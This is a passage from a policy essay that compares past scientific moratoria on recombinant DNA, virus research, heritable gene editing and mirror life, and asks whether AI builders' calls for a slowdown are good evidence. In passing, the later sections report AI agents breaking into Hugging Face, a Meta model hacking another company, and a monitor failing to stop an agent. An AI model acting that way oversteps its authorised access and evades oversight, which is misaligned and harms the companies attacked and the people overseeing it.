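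In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded. They set four levels of physical containment and banned six kinds of experiment. Over the next few years, scientists found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and was hard to make dangerous. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. The framework was still in place in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing it with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove "red tape for low-risk research".

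Biologists still disagree about whether the halt was worthwhile. Watson came to regret supporting it, and nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the experiments the signers feared. But the signers could not have known that in 1974, and they called for the halt so that they could find out. The halt and the guidelines may also have helped scientists avoid harsher rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped higher-risk recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months. Over the next two years Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research but passed none.

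### Why the halt held

Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and many of those depended on Cohen for the plasmid. He asked recipients to promise not to use it for the riskiest purposes. Most of the laboratories also depended on the same few funders. NIH paid for much of the American research, and in Britain the Medical Research Council told its own scientists to comply. A researcher who ignored the halt would have risked losing her next grant.

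The list of experiments was short and specific, so a biologist could easily tell whether it included hers. If it did, she could often work on something else until the meeting. Her rivals were waiting too, so she risked little by delaying for seven months.

The moratorium was also easier to keep because nobody was selling anything yet. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said that the techniques had no practical application so far, but predicted important ones. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with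 an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only months later. By then biologists had more to gain from breaking a halt, though one breach can't prove that a halt would have failed in 1977.

### Pauses in virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism a new property, such as spreading more easily. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals.

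In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this work, but the pause lasted a year. The US government published new rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous agents the month after it ended, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The researchers had said scientists should resume only in countries that had decided on the conditions for the research, so those who relied on US funding had to wait for the rules.

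Like the recombinant DNA halt, this pause involved few laboratories and a narrow set of experiments, and it held. But the flu researchers, who did not share Berg's doubts, defended their work as safe and valuable. They paused to give themselves time to explain it and governments time to discuss it. Practitioners may agree to stop because they fear outsiders will otherwise stop them for longer.

#### Rival statements and the 2014 funding pause

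In July 2014, American government laboratories admitted to a series of accidents with dangerous pathogens. The Cambridge Working Group, whose members included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, called for researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had credibly assessed the risks and benefits. The group suggested a modern version of the Asilomar conference, and more than 200 people signed its statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and that existing rules were adequate. More than 100 people, many of them virologists, signed its statement.

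The government sided partly with the critics. In October it paused funding for new projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported that the government also encouraged researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that the plan was "a knee-jerk reaction".

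The pause affected about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that the pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when NIH began funding the research again with an extra review for the riskiest proposals. Most of the researchers who lost funding had not agreed to stop. The government could stop them anyway because it paid for their work, but it had no such power over a foundation or foreign government that wanted to fund the same experiments.

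#### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2024 the White House extended its special reviews to more experiments, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would no longer accept applications for such research. It then began to suspend existing projects.

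Many of the suspended projects had little to do with pandemic viruses. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, found at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that an NIH official had flagged 172 more awards on various subjects for possible suspension. Twelve of the tuberculosis awards were in a category covering resistance to drugs and other treatments. ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, objected that NIH had stopped experiments that had been standard and safe in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years.

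Berg and colleagues had also worried about resistance, but they asked scientists to avoid only kinds that a bacterium did not already have, or combinations that did not exist in nature. That made it much easier to tell which experiments their request covered.

In July 2026, the United States Government (2026) set out a permanent policy banning federal funding for research that aims at, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or a wider range of hosts, if the result could seriously harm society. When a project might meet that definition, an independent body has to confirm that it doesn't before an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Purely computational research is mostly exempt. The government needs a new law to stop all privately funded work.

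Under the policy, a scientist with a banned project can't win approval by adding safeguards. The government plans to review the policy at least every four years but has not said what evidence would lead it to lift the ban. This approach may be right if the research is too dangerous for anyone to do, but it removes one of the reasons scientists had for cooperating in 1974.

Scientists whose research is legitimate have had to wait too. The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps all flagged research on hold until the agency has written its own requirements. The earlier suspensions also continue, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).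 Some scientists had therefore already waited about a year when the policy appeared, and they still did not know what they had to do to resume.

Microbiologists mostly disliked the policy. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM official argued that the country should invest in safer laboratories instead of banning work that helps prevent and treat illness. Lipsitch had cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, but even he thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A government that controls researchers' funds can therefore stop their work without their agreement, but it may alienate people who would have supported a narrower ban.

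### Heritable editing and the unilateralist's curse

A child born from an embryo, egg or sperm with edited genes can pass the changes on to descendants. CRISPR, which biologists developed in 2012, made such editing much cheaper and easier. In early 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, two signers of the 1974 letter, joined the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna and others in urging scientists not to attempt it in patients yet.

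That December, scientists from the United States, Britain, China and other countries held a summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. They did not call this a moratorium, and they supported laboratory research on embryos.

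Nobody could say when society would have reached a consensus, or who would announce it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies went further and suggested that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict conditions. A scientist who wanted to go ahead could therefore persuade himself that he had permission.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had hoped to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors had safer ways to protect them. Scientists around the world condemned him. Chinese investigators said that he had raised his own money and deliberately avoided supervision. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. By then a third child with edited genes had been born.

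#### Working out the curse

Almost everyone who could have done this had chosen not to, but one person's decision to go ahead was enough. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each act alone, at least one is likely to act even if most judge it unwise.

Suppose that 50 groups could each produce a gene-edited baby, and that each has a 2% chance of deciding to go ahead. The chance that all 50 refrain is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

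1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With only five groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Getting the risk down to 10% with 50 groups would mean lowering each group's chance of going ahead from 2% to about 0.2%. That would be hard to do by persuasion, since each group already has a 98% chance of holding back.

More time has the same effect as more groups. If the 2% is an annual chance, five groups also reach 64% after ten years. The recombinant DNA halt had to last only seven months before scientists agreed on conditions for resuming, whereas a permanent ban has to hold for every new generation of researchers.

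The group that goes ahead is also likely to have underestimated the risks. If 50 groups each estimate the danger and make honest errors, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to act. A researcher who notices that equally well-informed colleagues have all declined should therefore doubt her own judgement. She may still be right, and science would suffer if nobody ever defied a consensus, but she should be able to explain what her colleagues have missed.

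The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently. If all 50 depend on one funder and it refuses to pay, none of them can go ahead, however optimistic they are. He Jiankui avoided this check by finding his own funding. Colleagues can also stop someone if they know what he is planning. Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans before the announcement. Some advised him against going ahead, but none raised a public alarm.

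#### Calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable editing. The group included Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They wanted governments to promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Doudna did not sign and favoured strict regulation instead.

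Governments never made that joint promise, but many already had national bans. In a 2020 review of 96 countries with relevant policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly allowed it. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he wanted to follow He Jiankui's example, but the health ministry considered it premature and he is not known to have gone ahead. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members work mainly on treatments whose genetic changes patients can't pass on to their children, so they would lose little by stopping heritable editing and could suffer if another scandal damaged the field.

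Few scientists seem to want a permanent ban. Alyssa Armsby and colleagues surveyed 500 members of genetics societies in 2017, a year before He's announcement. About 78% favoured eventually using heritable editing to treat disease, but only about 32% then supported transferring edited embryos to a womb for clinical research. Many respondents did not edit genes themselves, so the results do not reflect practitioners alone, and He's conduct may have changed some minds since.

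Private investors are now funding research on embryo editing. In October 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be safe. Its backers reportedly include Sam Altman of OpenAI. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, has similar aims. Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration since 2015 from considering trials that involve edited embryos, but a company could look for a country with looser rules. Preventive says it will not go ahead unless its research shows the technique to be safe, though it will have investors hoping for a return when it makes that judgement.

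### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, mirror images like a pair of gloves. Almost all the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that life on Earth uses are left-handed, and almost all the sugars are right-handed. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, as WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains.

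Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Most antibiotics would not work against them, and the viruses and other predators that limit bacterial populations might not attack them. Mirror bacteria could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. WHO expects the ability to create mirror life to be at least a decade away and to require large investments.

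Some scientists who had worked towards mirror life gave up the goal before anyone reached it. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in Science that mirror organisms should not be created unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells and told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that she could list the steps needed to build one. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, other scientists behind the warning had also worked on mirror life before deciding against it. They believed nobody was still actively trying to create mirror bacteria, and several American funders had said they would not pay for it.

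The scientists gave up little of practical value. Drug developers want individual mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO notes that mirror bacteria could produce these molecules but thinks chemists could make enough without them. Slides from the National Academies show that the scientists who issued the warning wanted research on mirror-image drugs to continue. A scientist could support their request and keep a promising line of work, much as Nixon could renounce biological weapons in 1969 while keeping a nuclear deterrent.

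#### Where to draw the line

The harder question is how far research towards mirror life may go. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and a mirror ribosome could make large mirror proteins more easily than chemists can. It would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a discussion in Geneva in which participants identified the mirror ribosome as a crucial missing milestone. WHO reports that some scientists regard it as a red line.

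Other researchers have more to lose from that limit, including Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made some of the RNA needed for a mirror ribosome. In September 2025, Zhu discussed in Nature whether scientists should stop research on mirror-image molecular biology. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post published that week, noted that meetings in Manchester and at the National Academies were about to discuss where to draw red lines. By July 2026 scientists had still not settled the matter. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found that preventing mirror life was proving harder than the near-unanimous opposition would suggest.

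Stopping early might prevent useful research, but stopping late would leave more laboratories close to being able to make a mirror cell. If only five groups could ever make one, and each had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 10%. If cheaper tools raised the number of groups to 50, that chance would be 64%. By then, mirror ribosomes could also be valuable enough for companies to oppose limits on them.

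#### What followed in 2026

The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers responded to the warning by calling for a global forum to define red lines before mirror life becomes feasible, according to United Nations University. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is preparing recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. Its four co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen.

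These efforts are partly linked. The people who wrote the warning hold meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also provides staff for the Carnegie group and asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. Some of the apparent consensus therefore reflects good organisation by a few people. But organisers also need others to agree, and nobody seems to have published a strong case for creating mirror bacteria.

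The US government took the most concrete step. Its July policy treats creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal funding for it. Huxiu reported that no government had outlawed the research and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage. A private company could therefore still try to create mirror organisms. Advocates writing in Think Global Health argue that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and that scientists' concerns must become lasting policy.

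### Comparing the four cases

| | Recombinant DNA (1974) | Altered viruses (from 2012) | Heritable editing (from 2015) | Mirror life (from 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could go ahead** | Few laboratories | A few dozen specialists | Many laboratories and clinics | Nobody yet |
| **Control of funds** | A few public funders | Mostly public funders | Public funders, but private money is enough | Public funders so far |
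| **Visibility** | High, through publication | Fairly high, through publication and grants | Low until a birth | Fairly high while it needs a large project |
| **Commercial value** | Distant | Low | Potentially high | Low for organisms, higher for molecules |
| **Conditions for resuming** | A meeting within months, then guidelines | Clear in 2012 and 2014, missing from the 2026 ban | Safety and a vague social consensus | Strong evidence of safety |
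| **Result** | Held until Asilomar | The 2012 pause held, and the later ones relied on funders | One known violator | Nobody known to be trying |

The recombinant DNA moratorium had every condition in its favour, so we can't tell from it which condition mattered most. The pauses in virus research are easier to compare because they involved many of the same laboratories and funders. Researchers voluntarily kept to the narrow, temporary pause of 2012. The broad halt that began in 2025 depends on the government's control of grants, and many microbiologists oppose it. Practitioners seem more likely to consent to a pause that has clear limits and a way to resume. When they don't consent, control of funds matters most.

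Heritable editing had the least favourable conditions of the four cases, and it is the only one in which someone is known to have broken the halt outright. Yet a single violator in a decade is a good record for a technique that many laboratories could attempt. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and other scientists could still prevent further harm. The same record would be a disaster for mirror bacteria, because one release might be impossible to reverse. A society can rely less on researchers' restraint, however widely shared, when a single violation can do more harm.

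Berg's colleagues only had to postpone some experiments that nobody was yet paid to finish. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, which should make a halt easier. But those companies mostly spend private money and expect to sell the systems that worry their staff, and outsiders can't see what their chips are computing.

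## Whether practitioners' support is a reason to slow down

The biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 acted on a danger that few people outside their laboratories understood. Politicians now use similar reasoning about AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for federal action because "the very people building this technology" admitted that it could threaten humanity's future, according to Common Dreams. The argument runs:

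1. Practitioners learn about a technology's dangers before other people do.
2. Speaking against their own work costs them something, so those who do it probably mean it.
3. So if many practitioners favour slowing down, that is evidence that slowing down is wise.

How strongly practitioners' support counts as evidence for a slowdown depends on how likely they would be to support an unwise one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 40% chance that a slowdown is wise. If practitioners would support a slowdown 60% of the time when it is wise and 20% of the time when it isn't, their support should raise her estimate to 67%. But if they would profit from a slowdown, they might support an unwise one 50% of the time, so her estimate should rise only to 44%.

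A practitioner can understand a danger and be sincere about it, yet be wrong that slowing down is the best response.

### What builders know

Staff at AI companies use new models months before the public does. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Few outsiders could have judged the models unsafe to release, because few had used them.

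Practitioners have also sometimes accurately predicted the wider consequences of their work. In 1945, for example, James Franck's committee was roughly right about how soon another country could build an atomic bomb.

However, people who are good at building a technology may still predict its future badly. Grace and colleagues describe the researchers they surveyed as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". They asked some respondents for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked others for the chance that this would happen by a given year. Answers to the first question put the 50% point 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. Respondents also thought AI would probably need more than ten years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Axios reported in September 2026,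 less than three years later, that an OpenAI model had solved one.

That mistake was expecting progress to be slower than it was, so it gives little reason to ignore practitioners who worry about speed. Many of their worries also don't depend on long-range forecasts. An engineer can know that a monitor failed to stop an AI agent last month without knowing what AI will do in 2040. But she has no special knowledge of how China would respond to a slowdown or how many patients would wait longer for a treatment because of it. Her expertise therefore makes her a good source on the danger but a much weaker one on what to do about it.

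### Sincere but not typical

Some practitioners have a great deal to lose by speaking out, while others have almost nothing. Signing *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, took more courage at Meta than at Anthropic. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years, said he had rejected offers from other AI companies because of the power they were accumulating. Sacrifices like his are good evidence of sincerity, but people have also made large sacrifices for false beliefs.

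People who leave a field because they object to it are usually its strongest critics. People who think AI is too dangerous to build also seldom apply for jobs building it. AI staff should therefore be more optimistic than equally well-informed outsiders, so their worries should count for more. Anthropic may be an exception. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices. Nearly half of the first day's signers worked there, and many of them were probably worried about AI before they saw any internal evidence.

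Founders and investors are not typical either. Someone who has just started an AI company has good reason to want little regulation, and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reported that many founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week welcomed the White House's hands-off approach.

The best answer to this objection is to look for people who changed their minds after seeing new evidence. Dario Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to slow down made little sense, but in September 2026 he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. One executive's change of mind is weak evidence, particularly when he has a company to promote. A yearly survey of the same employees could show how many became worried because of what they saw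 at work.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI on 30 November 2026. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying but small ones can't. An audit costing $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it would bankrupt a start-up with revenue of $10 million. Olson (2026) points out in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that a slowdown could also preserve the leaders' advantage.

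Critics of the industry have made similar complaints. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that he wasn't worried enough to delay its stock market listing. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so quickly. Wimbish and Dayen would rather the government used existing laws than let the companies coordinate.

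A legislature can deal with the problem of fixed costs by exempting small companies. The New York and Massachusetts bills that the industry fought were aimed at the largest developers. The type of limit also affects whether a leading company keeps its lead. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. If every company waits equally long, one that is three months behind stays three months behind. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become until labs prove their safeguards. A rival could catch up while the leader waited at such a limit, so a company that cared only about its lead should prefer Amodei's rule. Under the shared limit, though, a rich company might prove its safeguards sooner and get ahead again.

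#### Lobbying against the rules

Public Citizen, a consumer group, accused the AI industry of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, 2026). There is evidence for the charge. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes how trade groups fought New York's AI safety bill. CCIA and SIIA (2026), two more trade associations, objected to a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers pay for an annual independent audit.

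OpenAI's record is mixed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that OpenAI opposed the bill's AI provisions but suggested the state consider a requirement like one in Illinois, which also calls for annual outside audits. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that even Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's support for the Illinois approach. The charge of hypocrisy therefore fits parts of the industry better than the industry as a whole.

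A company's lobbying is weak evidence of what its staff think. An engineer at OpenAI doesn't choose what the company's lobbyists tell legislators, and may not know. Officials should therefore treat a company's endorsement of a slowdown and its employees' signatures as separate evidence, and give the endorsement less weight.

### Zuckerberg's objection

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026, the day the employees' statement appeared. He argued that the important question was who would have access to superintelligence. In a longer essay that August, *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that it was "inherently problematic" to think that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. He wanted a balance of power instead, in which everyone could use the technology.

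新智元's *小扎炮轰AI末日论！超级智能要人人可用，少数人控制才危险* (2026), a Chinese article about the op-ed, recounts Zuckerberg's main example. If only one person could afford a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

The example works because a judge hears both sides and each lawyer can answer the other, but an engineered virus spreads before anyone can respond. Zuckerberg accepts part of this point. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he thinks broad access can improve cybersecurity but wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on biological risks. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay appeared days after a Meta model had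 hacked another company. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because Meta plans to offer AI agents to billions of people.

The employees had asked for tools to control the pace of AI, not for a few companies to own the technology. But Zuckerberg's worry applies to whoever operates those tools. An agency that could inspect every large data centre and stop any training run would be very powerful, and a government could use it against companies it disliked. That is a reason to limit the agency's powers by law and let courts review its orders.

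### What a delay costs

Slowing AI could also harm people it would have helped. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants slower progress, though he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Suppose faster progress would save five million lives a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to five million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 1,600. Someone who puts that chance above 10%, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic does, could easily think the delay worthwhile, but someone who puts it at one in a million could not. Others would object to letting real patients die to reduce a speculative risk, even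 if the delay saved more lives on average.

The calculation also depends on people using the year to make AI safer. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposals because he thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared it to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Practitioners are well placed to judge whether more time would help their research, but they have no special authority over how long patients should wait.

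#### Watson's regret

James Watson signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA but came to regret it. In articles for The New Republic in the late 1970s, he dismissed the danger as imaginary and complained that the rules wasted money and held up useful research. His own laboratory, Cold Spring Harbor, studied tumour viruses, which the rules restricted tightly. If he was right, some of the world's best-informed biologists had sincerely raised a false alarm about their own work.

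Paul Berg continued to defend the halt and thought it had helped to win the public's trust. Watson was also judging with hindsight, based partly on experiments that scientists had done carefully because of the guidelines. The halt could have been reasonable even if the feared danger turned out not to exist.

Anyone who cites Watson against the halt is also relying on a practitioner's judgement. His change of mind is a weaker argument for ignoring practitioners than for asking them again as they learn more. The seven-month halt did fairly little harm. The rules that followed lasted much longer, and his complaint is strongest against those that stayed in place after the evidence had changed.

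### What the public wants

Some critics accept that practitioners are well informed but think that elected governments should decide how fast AI advances. This objection is strong against an agreement among companies to set the pace, since nobody elected their executives. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

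The objection is weaker against the employees, because they asked the US government to act. An elected government that wanted to slow AI might be unable to do so without the tools they requested. Companies already set the pace without a vote, so leaving things as they are is no more democratic.

American polls from 2026 suggest that voters would accept some kind of slowdown:

| Pollster and date | What respondents considered | In favour | Against |
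|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or having no regulation | 63% for the ban | 17% for no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Banning more powerful systems, or setting mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban | 66% for standards |
| Just Capital, August | "Pausing or slowing AI development" to allow more careful evaluation of each release | 72% | Not given for the whole sample |
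| Data for Progress, September | A bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently | 68% | 25% |

The first two rows come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for a ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to safety standards, so most people who chose the ban in the first question probably wanted some control over AI rather than a halt.

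Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) summarises its survey question but doesn't give the exact wording. The summary combines pausing with slowing and mentions a benefit but no drawback. When Just Capital asked about drawbacks separately, 40% of respondents said that losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem. Support for a pause or slowdown was higher than average among people who used AI every day, at 78%, so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the result. The Data for Progress question covered both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, so its results can't show how many people wanted only one of them.

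The June and August polls used non-random online samples, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such large majorities. The polls suggest that the American public is at least as cautious as the researchers surveyed in 2023, about a third of whom preferred slower progress. The public's view is not independent evidence of danger, because many people have heard about the risks from practitioners, but it does show that the democratic objection isn't necessarily an argument for speed. The elected administration opposed a pause, but few voters based their choice on AI in 2024.

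### A hearing or a veto

Governments and managers have good reason to hear practitioners' views and measure them reliably, as long as practitioners know some things that others don't and most of them answer honestly. Even people who want AI to advance faster can support a confidential survey, since it might show that most staff agree with them.

Practitioners' support for slowing down would settle the matter only if they were right about the danger, how rivals would respond and what everyone else would lose, and if they were entitled to decide for people who never chose them. Practitioners often disagree about all of this, as the Chicago scientists did in 1945.

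A regulator could still use practitioners' knowledge to decide when a release needs outside review. Before a major release, it could ask a company's technical staff in confidence whether they had finished the safety tests and whether they trusted the results. If more than a quarter said the safeguards were inadequate, outside evaluators would have to examine the model before the company could release it. This would let staff force an investigation but not block the release themselves. A minority might misuse this power to delay every release, so the regulator would need to set a deadline for each review. Companies might also respond by hiring people who are less worried about safety.

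The evaluators would also have to be independent. Karpf doubts that evaluators working inside a company can be, because they would either earn the industry's very high salaries or eventually apply for jobs with those salaries. He notes that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can fine the banks. AI evaluators would probably need similar backing, with public funding and a legal right to see the models.
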